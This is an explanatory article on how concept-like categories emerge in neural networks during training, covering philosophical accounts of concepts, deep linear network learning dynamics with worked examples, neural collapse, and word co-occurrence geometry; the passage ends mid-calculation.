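# How concept-like categories form in neural networks during training

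## What counts as a category, and what training changes

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. As it learns, it comes to treat many different inputs alike, though nobody programmed it to group them. A network that sorts animal photographs responds in much the same way to thousands of different cats, and one that writes text continues sentences about sparrows much as it does sentences about finches. Psychologists and philosophers have long argued about what it takes for a person to have a concept such as "bird". The same question arises for networks, but researchers can read and change every number inside them.

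A language model is a network that learns from text to predict what comes next. Suppose one was trained on text that used "robin" and "penguin" in thousands of sentences but never used "wug". We can give it the sentence "A wug is a bird" and compare the probabilities it assigns to two continuations, one where the wug has feathers and one where it has an engine. If the model favours the feathers, it has applied a property of birds to a word it never saw in training. *COMPS* (2022), a collection of test sentences for language models, similarly introduces a made-up word as an example of a familiar concept and checks whether the word inherits the concept's properties. Changing "is a" to "is a type of" left the models' preferences the same about 90% of the time, so the preferences do not depend on one exact wording.

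*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) tests four small chat models on real categories with an invented property. A typical question is whether robins are daxable, given that birds are daxable. "Daxable" is a made-up word, so the models could not have learned the answer from their training text. Across 4,032 pairs of categories, half of them nested (bird, robin) and half not, the models leaned towards the right answer in 79 to 90% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. They also leaned more towards "yes" when the two categories were more similar. Sloman (1998) found the same effect in people, who extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even though they agree that both are birds.

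These models may have a category of birds, or only many similarities that happen to add up to one. Which is true depends partly on what "category" means and partly on what happens inside the model between question and answer.

### Weights, activations and training

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

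a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation (b is another adjustable number). Activations change with every input, while only training changes the weights. The same weights therefore produce different activations for "robin" and "penguin", and if the network groups the two, the weights must make their activations alike in some respect that later layers respond to. Researchers loosely use "representation" for any pattern of activations that carries information about something. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that philosophers usually also require that the system use the information and that the pattern be capable of being wrong.

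Training needs a score. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any stretch of text it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The usual loss, the number that training tries to lower, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. If the model gives "be" a probability of 0.25 after "To be or not to", the loss is 1.39; at 0.5 it would be 0.69. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight, how the loss L would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

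w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. The procedure runs over billions of examples, and no part of it defines a category for birds. But if "robin" and "sparrow" tend to come before the same words, a weight change that treats them similarly lowers the loss on sentences about either. Any push towards grouping them has to come from an effect like this.

Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token starts out as a vector (a list of numbers) that is the same wherever the token occurs. Each layer then adds something to that vector, drawing partly on earlier tokens through an operation called attention. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information about the class to the vector for "it". The running vector at each token is called the residual stream. By the middle layers, the vector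 for "robin" in a sentence about a garden will differ from the one in a sentence about Batman, which makes it hard to say where in the network the concept of a robin is.

Training a chat model takes two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. After this stage it continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant, first on example conversations and then on people's rankings of its answers. Rodriguez and colleagues used post-trained models because the versions that were only pretrained did worse on the daxable questions. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and researchers can run the same test on a series of them to see roughly when a grouping appeared. To look inside a model, researchers often use a linear probe, a simple classifier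 trained to predict a property, such as bird or not-bird, from the activations.

### What a concept might be

A researcher with a probe still has to decide what to look for, and the existing accounts of concepts point to different things.

In the oldest account, a concept is a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives the stock example: something is a bachelor if, and only if, it is an unmarried man. To find such a concept in a network, we would look for separate representations of "unmarried" and "man", a step that combines them, and a sharp boundary within which all members are treated equally. A model with this kind of concept for birds would extend a new property, such as "daxable", to penguins as readily as to robins. The account has two well-known problems. Philosophers have produced hardly any definitions that withstand criticism (decades of work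 on "knowledge" have not produced an agreed one), and definitions don't explain why people are quicker to confirm that apples are fruit than that plums are.

Wittgenstein used games to challenge the assumption behind definitions, that things sharing a name must share a property. Shawver's *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* reprints the passage with commentary. Board games have much in common with card games, but some features drop out and others appear. Patience has no opponent, and a child throwing a ball against a wall neither wins nor loses. Games are linked by overlapping likenesses, which Wittgenstein called family resemblances and compared to a thread whose strength comes from many fibres, none of which runs the whole length. One can draw a boundary around "game" for a special purpose, but people used the word perfectly well before anyone drew one. A network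 could therefore recognize games from a weighted sum of many partial cues, and one should not expect it to have a single unit that switches on for every game and for nothing else.

Rosch and Mervis (1975) measured this in *Family Resemblances*. They had 400 students list attributes for 120 things, 20 from each of six categories such as fruit and vehicles. In four categories exactly one attribute applied to all 20 members, and in the other two none did. They gave each attribute a weight equal to the number of members that had it, and scored each member by adding up the weights of its attributes. For example, suppose a robin, a sparrow, a duck and a penguin all have feathers (weight 4), all but the penguin fly (3), the robin and sparrow sing (2) and nest in trees (2), and the duck and penguin swim (2). The robin scores 11, the duck 9 and the penguin 6.

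In the real data these scores followed people's ratings of how typical each member was very closely, with rank correlations from 0.84 to 0.94. The five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle, train) shared 36 attributes; the five least typical, among them the blimp and the elevator, shared two. Rosch and Mervis suggest that this is why people feel so sure that a category has an essence: they think of the best examples, and the best examples do have a lot in common. Mere frequency is the obvious rival explanation, since people see more robins than penguins, but the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* points out that rugs are as common a sight as tables and much less typical as furniture. (A language model's exposure to words is another matter, and there frequency needs checking each time.)

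Prototype theory builds on results like these. It treats a concept as a summary of typical features, and a thing falls under the concept if it matches enough of them. The natural counterpart in a network is a central point among the activations for birds, for example, with a response that weakens as inputs get further from that point. The theory works best for quick judgements. It has trouble explaining why most people, including children, say that a dog is still a dog after surgeons have altered it to look like a raccoon, because comparing appearances would not give that answer. It also has trouble with combined concepts. People expect a pet fish to be brightly coloured, though bright colours are not part of the prototype for either pets or fish.

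A category may have no stored summary at all. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that judgements derive entirely from stored examples, which are retrieved according to how closely they resemble the new item. In the simplest version, the probability of answering "bird" is the new item's total similarity to stored birds, divided by its total similarity to everything stored. If a new animal resembles a stored robin at 0.8, a sparrow at 0.7, a penguin at 0.1 and a bat at 0.4, the probability of answering "bird" is 1.6/2.0, or 0.8. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* explores whether the same summed similarity explains typicality ratings. A network could therefore treat robins as better birds than penguins without having formed a prototype. A better way to distinguish a prototype from stored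 examples would be to remove particular training examples and see whether the network's responses to similar items change.

These accounts all treat concepts as something in the head. A rival tradition holds that having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Critics reply that this ability still needs explaining, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the mental-representation view as the standard one today. The ability view is practical for networks because it requires neither mental states nor consciousness, and Räz (2023) adopts a version of it for that reason in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*. His version requires a network to sort instances correctly and to capture some of the relations that make up a concept's meaning, such as that a cat is an animal and usually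 has fur.

Some psychologists instead liken concepts to terms in a small theory, which explains the raccoon case well. Pluralists hold that different structures do different jobs, and eliminativists conclude from the same variety that psychology should drop the word "concept". None of these accounts is generally accepted, so for work on networks it seems best to use a test that is compatible with most of them.

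### Four marks of a concept-like category

Call a grouping of inputs a concept-like category to the extent that it has these marks:

1. It extends to new cases.
2. Its membership has an orderly structure, with typical and marginal members or else a clear boundary.
3. It recurs across contexts.
4. It affects the network's output.

The new cases used to test for a category must be absent from the training data. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), a study of how sequence models learn words, tests models on 80 items where they must pick the right feature for a noun that appeared in training, and on 200 others where the noun did not. A model can do well on the 80 items by retrieval alone, and according to the paper's title, the models showed retrieval without the wider generalisation.

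The second mark rules out little, since almost any stable grouping has either an edge or a gradient. But because it allows gradients, networks don't have to meet a standard that people fail. In *Natural categories* (1978), thirty students judged 540 pairs such as "apple, fruit" on two occasions. They agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not, but they disagreed about bookends and often changed their own answers the second time.

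A probe alone can't establish the fourth mark, because it can find information that the network never uses. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore located the part of the activations that seemed to carry "B is a kind of A", transplanted it from one question into another, and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. With a measure of similarity based on human judgements, it did in 80 to 85% of cases at the best locations. The figure fell to between 63 and 67% when they kept only members unlike their category and outsiders resembling it (by this measure a bee is closer to "bird" than a penguin is). With a similarity measure based on word use, the drop was much smaller. The models seem to use a mixture of membership and resemblance, in proportions that are hard to determine.

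A lookup table that pairs "robin" and "penguin" with "has feathers" fails the first mark at once, because it has no entry for "wug". A big enough table could avoid this failure. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by searching a database of all possible exchanges. No behavioural test would expose it, because no case would be new to it. Only looking inside would show that it stores separate entries without grouping them. Millière and Buckner note that language models are not literally like this, since they memorise some passages word for word but have a limited capacity to do so, and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. Models may still succeed only on cases close enough to their training examples, so how well a model passes the first mark depends on how far the new cases are from those examples.

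A thermostat does surprisingly well. It groups 12 degrees with 17.3 as too cold, extends the grouping to temperatures it has never registered, has a perfectly clear boundary, and turns the heating on accordingly. Where it falls short is recurrence. One could say that "too cold" recurs in summer and winter, but recurrence is only interesting when something else in the input varies that might have upset the grouping, and a thermostat has just the one input. (Those who find three marks out of four too generous to a thermostat have a point, and it is a reason to say "concept-like".)

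An image classifier can show more of the four marks. Räz discusses a network that learned to assign scene labels such as "airfield" and "hangar" and developed units that respond to airplanes, though "airplane" was not one of the labels. Such a unit can respond to new photographs, more strongly to some than to others, and is useful for more than one label. Researchers have to intervene on the unit to establish whether it affects the output. Räz warns that even if all four marks are present, the researcher has supplied the word "airplane". The network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and in ordinary photographs both descriptions fit the same patch of the image. The marks can establish that there is a grouping, but not what it should be called.

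### A list of concepts, or a pattern that shifts

Researchers disagree about the third mark. Many think a trained network contains a fixed list of concepts, each keeping its meaning in every context, so that understanding the network would largely mean writing out the list. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) describes the geometric form of this idea, in which each concept has a stable vector, as the dominant view in machine learning. The view has had practical success, since people can steer a model's behaviour by adding a single vector to its activations.

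On the other view, training leaves behind a way of responding, and the model forms groupings anew in each context. "Chicken" belongs with "sparrow" in a field guide and with "beef" in a recipe, and neither grouping has to be the model's real category. Hu and colleagues favor this view, with a qualification. They report that a change of context moves each concept in its own direction and by its own amount, while the relations between concepts stay consistent. If that is right, the relations are stable even though the individual vectors are not. A defender of the inventory view can answer that a concept may keep its identity while its context adds to the activations. In practice, the two views differ on whether a category found in one context can be used in another, and how much of it is lost.

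## Why broad distinctions are learned before fine ones

In many networks, concept-like groupings form in a regular order during training. The psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland showed this in their book *Semantic Cognition* (2004). They trained a small network with several layers to predict the properties of living things such as canaries, salmon, oaks and roses. Early in training, the network's internal activations were much the same for every item. They then separated into animals and plants, later into birds, fish, trees and flowers, and finally into individual items. Researchers call this progressive differentiation, and it happens over the course of training. In a trained network, classes also become more separated from the early layers to the late ones, but *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) treats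 that as a separate phenomenon.

A simulation can show that a network learns broad distinctions before fine ones without showing why. The cause could be the data, the number of layers or the nonlinear function f that each unit applies. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) removed f in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. The network still learned broad distinctions first, and the equations describing its learning became simple enough to solve exactly.

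### A network simple enough to solve

Their network has one input unit for each item, a hidden layer, and one output unit for each property. Every unit just adds up its weighted inputs. If the matrix W¹ holds the weights from input to hidden layer and W² those from hidden layer to output, the predicted properties of an item x are

ŷ = W²W¹x

The hidden layer changes how the network learns, although a single matrix could compute anything that these two matrices can.

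After each item, gradient descent adjusts both sets of weights to reduce the squared error. If the steps are small, the weights hardly move during one pass through all the items, and only the averages matter. Saxe and colleagues also assume that the inputs for different items are uncorrelated. What drives learning is then a single table, Σ, of which properties go with which items. A standard operation called singular value decomposition splits the table into a sum of simple patterns, or modes:

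Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each mode, the vector v gives every item a position on some dimension, for example positive for animals and negative for plants. The vector u gives every property a weight on the same dimension, positive for moving and negative for having roots. The singular value s measures how much of the table the mode accounts for. When the network starts from small random weights, it learns each mode almost independently of the others.

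A mode has to pass through two layers to reach the output. Call its strength in the first layer c and in the second d, so that the network as a whole transmits a = cd. Gradient descent changes each strength in proportion to the other:

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)
τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

Here τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate and the number of items. While c and d are both close to zero, neither gets much of a push, however large the error is. Starting from small weights they stay roughly equal, and the two equations combine into one:

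τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth therefore needs some strength already in place (a) and some error still to remove (s − a). The solution is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays flat for a long time, rises quickly and levels off at s. Going from a small initial strength ε to within ε of the final value takes about

t ≈ (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

The logarithm varies little, so a mode that is twice as strong takes roughly half as long.

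A shallow network, with one matrix between input and output, follows τ db/dt = s − b instead, where b is the mode's strength. Because this equation lacks the factor a, every mode starts growing at once and closes the same fraction of its remaining gap in each unit of time. The learning time, τ ln(s/ε), is nearly the same for all modes, so the network does not learn them in stages.

Saxe and colleagues used artificial data generated from a family tree to explain why broad distinctions are stronger than fine ones. Each property starts as a yes or a no at the top of the tree and has a small chance of flipping along every branch, so items whose branches split recently share more properties. They proved that the modes of such data follow the branches of the tree and that the singular values shrink with each level down the tree. Roughly, the distinction between animals and plants accounts for some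 variation in every item, whereas the distinction between two birds concerns only those two. Word statistics also contain hierarchies, so the argument may apply to text.

### Four items worked through

Saxe and colleagues illustrate the theory with four items, whose properties we can set out as follows.

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
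| Roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To find the modes, count the properties that each pair of items shares. Every item shares three with itself. The two animals share two with each other, as do the two plants, and an animal and a plant share only growing. In the order canary, salmon, oak, rose, the overlap matrix is

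[3 2 1 1]
[2 3 1 1]
[1 1 3 2]
[1 1 2 3]

A pattern that treats all four items alike has the eigenvalue 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. One that gives animals a plus and plants a minus has 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The patterns that set canary against salmon and oak against rose each have 3 − 2 = 1. The singular values are the square roots of these numbers. (Strictly, averaging over four items divides each of them by four, but that factor can go into τ and ε.) With ε = 0.001, the learning times come out like this:

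| What the mode separates | Singular value | Time with a hidden layer | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the average item) | 2.65 | 3.0τ | 7.9τ |
| Animals from plants | 1.73 | 4.3τ | 7.5τ |
| Canary from salmon | 1 | 6.9τ | 6.9τ |
| Oak from rose | 1 | 6.9τ | 6.9τ |

Suppose the first mode is complete and the others have not started. The network then predicts the average of each property for every item: 1 for growing, 0.5 for moving, 0.5 for having roots and 0.25 for each of the rest. The second mode lowers the canary's value for roots to 0 and raises its value for moving to 1. But the canary and the salmon still get identical predictions, and since one of the two flies, the network now predicts 0.5 for flying for both. The three modes that affect the salmon's value for flying contribute +0.25, +0.25 and −0.5, so it rises to 0.5 before falling to 0. It rises even though no training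 example showed a flying salmon and the total error over all items and properties fell throughout.

The peaks of the two mistaken predictions approach 0.5 only when the network starts from very small weights. The times in the table mark when each mode is essentially complete, but a mode reaches half strength at about half that time, so the stages overlap. With ε = 0.001, the prediction that canaries have roots peaks at about 0.31, and the prediction that salmon fly peaks at about 0.38. If ε is a thousand times smaller, the peaks rise to 0.45 and 0.48. Without a hidden layer, the modes' contributions grow in proportion to each other and cancel at every moment, so neither error appears.

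The same stages determine how broadly the network extends a new property. Suppose we teach it that canaries have a made-up property, "daxable", by setting only the weights from the hidden layer to a new output unit. The unit's output for any other item then depends on how similar that item's hidden activations are to the canary's. When the network has learned only the first mode, the output is 1.0 for canaries, salmon and oaks. After the second mode, it is still 1.0 for salmon but drops to 0.21 for oaks. At the end of training, it is 0.37 for salmon and 0.14 for oaks. Saxe and colleagues point out that children also tend to extend new facts more narrowly as they get older.

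### Children's errors, typical members and coherent categories

A deep linear network temporarily makes false generalisations during training, even though it learns only from associations in an environment that never changes. Children make similar errors. They sometimes say that worms have bones, for example, which they can't have learned by looking at worms. Some psychologists took such errors as evidence against learning by association, because they thought a learner who only accumulates facts should get steadily more accurate about each one. The network is a counterexample to that argument.

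That answers the objection, but it doesn't establish that children make errors the same way. The network always errs by predicting the average for whatever category it has distinguished so far. A child who says worms have bones might be doing something similar, or might be reasoning from a rough idea of what a body needs to hold itself up.

Children also do not always learn the broadest categories first, as the theory suggests they should. *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition* (2015) cites two studies in which a middle level came first. Mervis and Crisafi (1982) found that children mastered basic-level categories (such as "bird" or "chair") by two and a half but finer ones only by five and a half. Behl-Chadha (1996) found that three-month-olds could distinguish pictures of tables from chairs or beds but showed no sensitivity to the difference between furniture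 and vehicles.

Saxe and colleagues reply that the advantage of the basic level shows up mostly in naming tasks with older children, whereas studies of children who don't yet speak support the broad-to-fine order. This doesn't explain Behl-Chadha's results, which came from three-month-olds. They also reply that the middle level is strongest in some data, where the categories at that level are very unlike one another. In the four-item case, if each item has n properties and shares a of them with its sibling and b with each of the others, the broad mode has the eigenvalue n + a − 2b and the fine one n − a. The broad mode is therefore stronger whenever a is larger than b. The order would reverse only if a canary shared more with an oak than with a salmon. Tables and chairs may look that different to a three-month-old, but this would have to be measured.

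It is easier to make the two learning times nearly equal. If each item had ten properties of its own instead of one, the eigenvalues would be 12 and 10, and the learning times would be 2.4τ and 2.5τ. Broad distinctions would still be learned first, but the separate stages would be hard to notice.

The theory is more persuasive on typicality. Rosch and Mervis scored members of a category by a weighted sum of their attributes, but their method needed the categories in advance. In the network, an item's typicality is its position on the mode's dimension. This position is also a weighted sum of the item's properties, but the weights are determined by the data alone. On the animal side of our example, moving counts for 1, flying and swimming count for 0.5 each, and growing counts for 0. A worm, which grows and moves but neither flies nor swims, is therefore two-thirds as far along the animal side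 as a canary. The weights also serve as the prototype, since they are an average of the items' properties that gives typical items more weight.

This removes a circularity that had troubled earlier accounts. To know which properties matter for a category, one needs to know its members, and the other way round. The network learns both together, provided that the category stands out enough. Saxe and colleagues work out how much is enough for a category of Kₒ items and K_f properties in an environment of Nₒ items and N_f properties. If a property occurs with probability p inside the category and q elsewhere, the category's coherence is

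C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

The network doesn't learn a category whose coherence, C, is 1 or less. For example, with 1,000 items, 1,600 properties, p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the first factor in C is 1. A category of 40 items and 40 properties then has a coherence of 1.26, which is above this threshold, while one of 30 items and 30 properties has a coherence of 0.71, and the network can't distinguish it from noise.

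### Which assumptions matter

Linearity is the most drastic assumption. A linear network adds up the effects of its inputs, so one input can't change the effect of another. Saxe and colleagues list context-dependent computation among the things their model can't capture. For example, the model couldn't group "chicken" with "sparrow" in one setting and with "beef" in another.

Nonlinear networks can also learn in stages. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains these stages through saddles, which are settings of the weights where the gradient is zero although some directions still lead downhill. Training becomes very slow near a saddle. The paper shows that a wide network at a saddle can behave exactly like a narrower one, and that in the cases it analyses, training tends to move from one saddle to the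 next by adding effective units. A unit may be a neuron, an image filter or one of the parallel attention operations in a transformer. The paper reports this behaviour in simulations of several kinds of small network, including networks with ReLU, a common choice of f that sets negative values to zero.

The order from simple to complex therefore carries over, where "simple" means that few units would suffice. In the linear network, this is also an order from broad to fine, because each added unit corresponds to a mode of the data. In a ReLU network, each added unit puts another kink in the function, which need not correspond to a finer category. The reason for the stages can also differ. In linear networks, they come from differences in strength between the modes of the data. In a simplified form of attention, Zhang and colleagues trace them to differences in the units' starting weights,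 so some units learn earlier than others by chance.

For deeper nonlinear networks, the proofs cover less. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, analyse how such a network leaves its first saddle, at zero weights. Along the best escape route, one direction dominates each of the deeper layers. Its singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^¼ times any other, so in layer 16 it is at least twice as large. This result covers only the first step, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes establishing the full sequence of saddles in deeper networks as an open problem. In experiments, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that networks usually learned simpler mappings faster, but the order reversed for an image network trained with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. The same kind of network showed the usual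 order when trained with plain gradient descent.

The stages depend on the second assumption, small initial weights, and on the two layers starting out balanced. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) solves the linear case for layers of unequal strength. As the imbalance grows, the sigmoids become exponential curves and the deep network learns much like a shallow one, with all modes progressing together. The effect is harder to predict in nonlinear networks, where *Get rich quick* (2024) finds that unbalanced layers can produce either kind of learning. Small initial weights also make the learned similarities between items more consistent across networks. When Saxe and colleagues trained two networks from different small random weights, individual hidden units responded differently, but the similarities between items were almost the same in both networks. Networks that started from large weights also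 gave the right answers, but the similarities differed from one network to another.

Whether inputs are correlated matters less than one might expect. A network trained on pictures gets overlapping inputs, because canaries look like robins. But the learning equations multiply the input correlations by the network's current mapping, which is close to zero at the start, so the correlations have almost no effect on the first stage of learning. Zhang and colleagues show this in a more general derivation. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* finds that, in a deep linear network, input correlations change the strength at which a mode settles but not how fast the network learns it.

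The uninformative first stage also appears in larger networks. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, prove that deep linear networks with bias terms (the adjustable b in each unit) begin by learning the average answer while ignoring the input. They observed the same phase in convolutional networks, which are built for images, on hierarchical tasks, and in people. So when a network half-predicts that canaries have roots, it may have learned nothing about canaries yet, rather than something false. The flying salmon is a better example of a false generalisation, because the network has already put salmon in a category by the time it predicts that they fly.

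Whether language models learn broad distinctions first is a matter for their checkpoints, since their data, depth and optimisers all depart from the theory.

### When a grouping first becomes possible

In the linear theory, a mode is present from the start at strength ε and grows smoothly. In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) instead proposes that a grouping becomes possible at a definite moment. The method attaches a passive clustering model to the network, which describes the activations as a mixture of round clusters. All the cluster centres start at the average activation. The clusters share a precision β, the inverse of their variance, so a high β means tight clusters.

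Whether the centres stay together depends on how far the activations spread. If they spread less than one cluster covers, separating the centres makes the fit worse. Once the variance along some direction exceeds 1/β, separating them makes it better. The critical precision is

β_c = 1 / λ_max

where λ_max is the variance of the activations along their widest direction. With β = 2, for example, the centres stay together while that variance is 0.4 (β_c = 2.5) and become unstable when it reaches 0.8 (β_c = 1.25). They then move apart along the widest direction, and small random differences decide which centre goes which way. Mathematicians call this kind of change a bifurcation. The same analysis applies again inside each cluster, which gives a sequence of splits. Since the widest direction goes first, this fits the order from broad to fine, though what splits is the observer's clusters and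 not necessarily anything that the network uses.

Yang distinguishes the point when the single cluster becomes unstable from when separate groups become visible. Just past the critical point, the separation grows very slowly, so the groups can take a long time to appear. A striking example is grokking, where a network fits its training examples early and only much later gets new ones right. Yang trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97 (as on a clock with 97 hours). β passed its critical value, β_c, at about step 37, but the networks began to answer new sums correctly only at about step 8,900. Weaker weight decay, a constant pull of the weights towards zero, lengthened the wait to about 147,000 steps. Without weight decay, no network generalised within 50,000 steps.

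β also passed β_c at about step 36 in the networks that never generalised, and the ratio β/β_c ended higher in them than in any that did. Crossing the threshold may be necessary for a grouping to form, but it happened in every run, so it doesn't predict which networks will generalise. In these runs, weight decay separated the networks that generalised from those that didn't.

The evidence from language models is even less direct. The activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, are already so stretched along one direction that Yang's observer starts past the critical point, so no crossing can be seen. Yang therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the finished model's activations. This second network rewrites activations as sums of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned list. Yang scored each latent's purity, meaning how consistently the tokens that activated it most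 belonged to one part of speech. Before the bifurcation, a latent's purity barely predicted its final purity. By step 1,000 of 20,000, the rank correlation between the two was 0.41. The latents in the top tenth at that step ended with an average purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth and 0.22 for random tokens.

A latent's early specialisation partly predicts how specialised it will end up. That could also be true if latents tend to keep improving in whatever direction they start, with no special role for the bifurcation. The language model's weights stayed fixed throughout, so it had already learned its distinctions, and the experiment shows only when categories appeared in the autoencoder.

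## How the data and the training task decide which categories appear

The linear network of Saxe and colleagues grouped canaries with salmon because its task gave them properties in common. If we train the same network on the same items but have it output only each item's name, every item has one property, which no other item shares. The overlap matrix then has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so all its eigenvalues are 1 and no pattern is stronger than any other. With no shared properties to learn, the network never goes through a stage in which it represents canaries and salmon only as animals.

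### Categories imposed by labels

An image classifier has a similar task, except that many examples share each label. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training standard image classifiers long after they got almost every training example right, and tracked the activations in the last layer before the output. The activations for each class converged towards their average, while the class averages spread out until they were all equally far apart. Papyan and colleagues called this neural collapse.

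The angles follow from the symmetry. Measure the C class averages from their common centre and scale them to length 1. They add up to zero, and every pair has the same cosine c, so the squared length of their sum gives

0 = C + C(C − 1)c, and therefore c = −1/(C − 1)

With three classes, the cosine is −0.5 and the averages form an equilateral triangle. With ten classes, the cosine is −0.11, which corresponds to an angle of about 96 degrees.

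Training continues in this direction after the answers are right because the loss, −ln p, never quite reaches zero, and a larger gap between the score of the right class and the other scores always lowers it a little further. Weight decay limits how large the weights can get. Within that limit, the best arrangement puts every example of a class where the gap is widest, and differences between examples of the same class bring no benefit.

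If robins and penguins both carry the label "bird", a fully collapsed network gives them the same activations in its last layer, so typical and marginal members become indistinguishable. Relations between classes disappear too, so a cat is as far from a dog as from a lorry. Of the accounts of concepts in the first section, this comes closest to the definitional account, in which a concept has a sharp boundary and all its members count equally.

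The activations of real networks do not collapse completely. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, into five pairs and trained a network on the merged labels. The activations seemed to collapse into five clusters, but the small variation left inside each cluster still reflected the original classes. A clustering program recovered all ten classes almost as accurately as a network trained on the ten original labels. The labels determined the large distances between activations in the last layer, but the small distances still reflected similarities between the images.

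### Categories nobody labelled

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each token in its vocabulary. But a text can continue in many ways, and words such as "robin" and "sparrow" share many of their continuations. Their training targets therefore overlap, as they would not if each item had a single label of its own.

The linguist Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that words differ in meaning to the extent that they occur in different surroundings, and another linguist, J. R. Firth, wrote in 1957 that you know a word "by the company it keeps". This idea is called the distributional hypothesis. Philosophers still dispute it as an account of what meaning is, but as a claim about what a program can learn from text, it got strong support in 2013 from word2vec, a small network that learns one vector per word by predicting which words occur near each other.

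We can work out what word2vec learns by counting. Let P_ij be the share that words i and j make up of all nearby pairs of words in a body of text, and let P_i and P_j be the shares of the two words on their own. If words occurred independently, P_ij would equal P_iP_j. The logarithm of the ratio between them is called pointwise mutual information:

PMI = ln(P_ij / P_iP_j)

Say "robin" accounts for 0.1% of words, "nest" for 0.2%, and the two together for 0.0006% of nearby pairs. Chance would give 0.0002%, so the ratio is 3 and the PMI is 1.10. Levy and Goldberg (2014) showed that, up to a constant, word2vec's training pushes the inner product of two words' vectors towards their PMI. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, work with a close relative that always stays between −2 and 2:

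M_ij = 2(P_ij − P_iP_j) / (P_ij + P_iP_j)

For "robin" and "nest" this comes to 1. Training amounts to finding vectors whose inner products reproduce the table M as closely as possible. The best solution keeps the table's strongest patterns (its leading eigenvectors, which correspond to the modes in the linear network) and scales each by the square root of its eigenvalue.

The vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are words, so they can't reproduce every entry in the table. They mostly preserve patterns that many words share. Two words with similar rows therefore get similar vectors even if they rarely occur together, which is how a table of which words occur together can yield groups of words that appear in similar contexts.

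### How a tree gets into the vectors

WordNet is a hand-built database that links English nouns by the relation "is a kind of", so that "owl" hangs below "bird" and "bird" below "animal". Nava and Wyart counted words in English Wikipedia that occur within 16 words of each other, with closer pairs counting for more. On average, the fewer steps there are between two words in the WordNet tree, the more they co-occur. A simple exponential fits the averages well:

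f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235d)

Here d is the number of steps, and each extra step multiplies the association by 0.29. An example tree has seven words, with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" below "plant", and "bird" and "fish" below "animal".

| Steps | Example | Association f(d) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird, bird | 1.967 |
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.572 |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.166 |
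| 3 | bird, plant | 0.048 |
| 4 | bird, flower | 0.014 |

To find the patterns in this table, we assign a number to each of the seven words. For each word, we then multiply every word's number, including its own, by the association between the two words, and add up the seven products. If the seven sums equal the original numbers times a single factor, the original numbers form an eigenvector and the factor is its eigenvalue.

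The split between birds and fish assigns +1 to "bird", −1 to "fish" and 0 to everything else. The sum for "bird" is 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80. Every word other than these two is equally far from birds and fish, so its two contributions cancel to 0. The eigenvalue is 1.80, the same as for the split between flowers and trees.

For animals against plants, give "animal" +1, "bird" and "fish" +0.87, the three plant words the same numbers with a minus sign, and "organism" 0. "Animal" then adds up

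1.967 + 2(0.87)(0.572) − 0.166 − 2(0.87)(0.048) = 2.71

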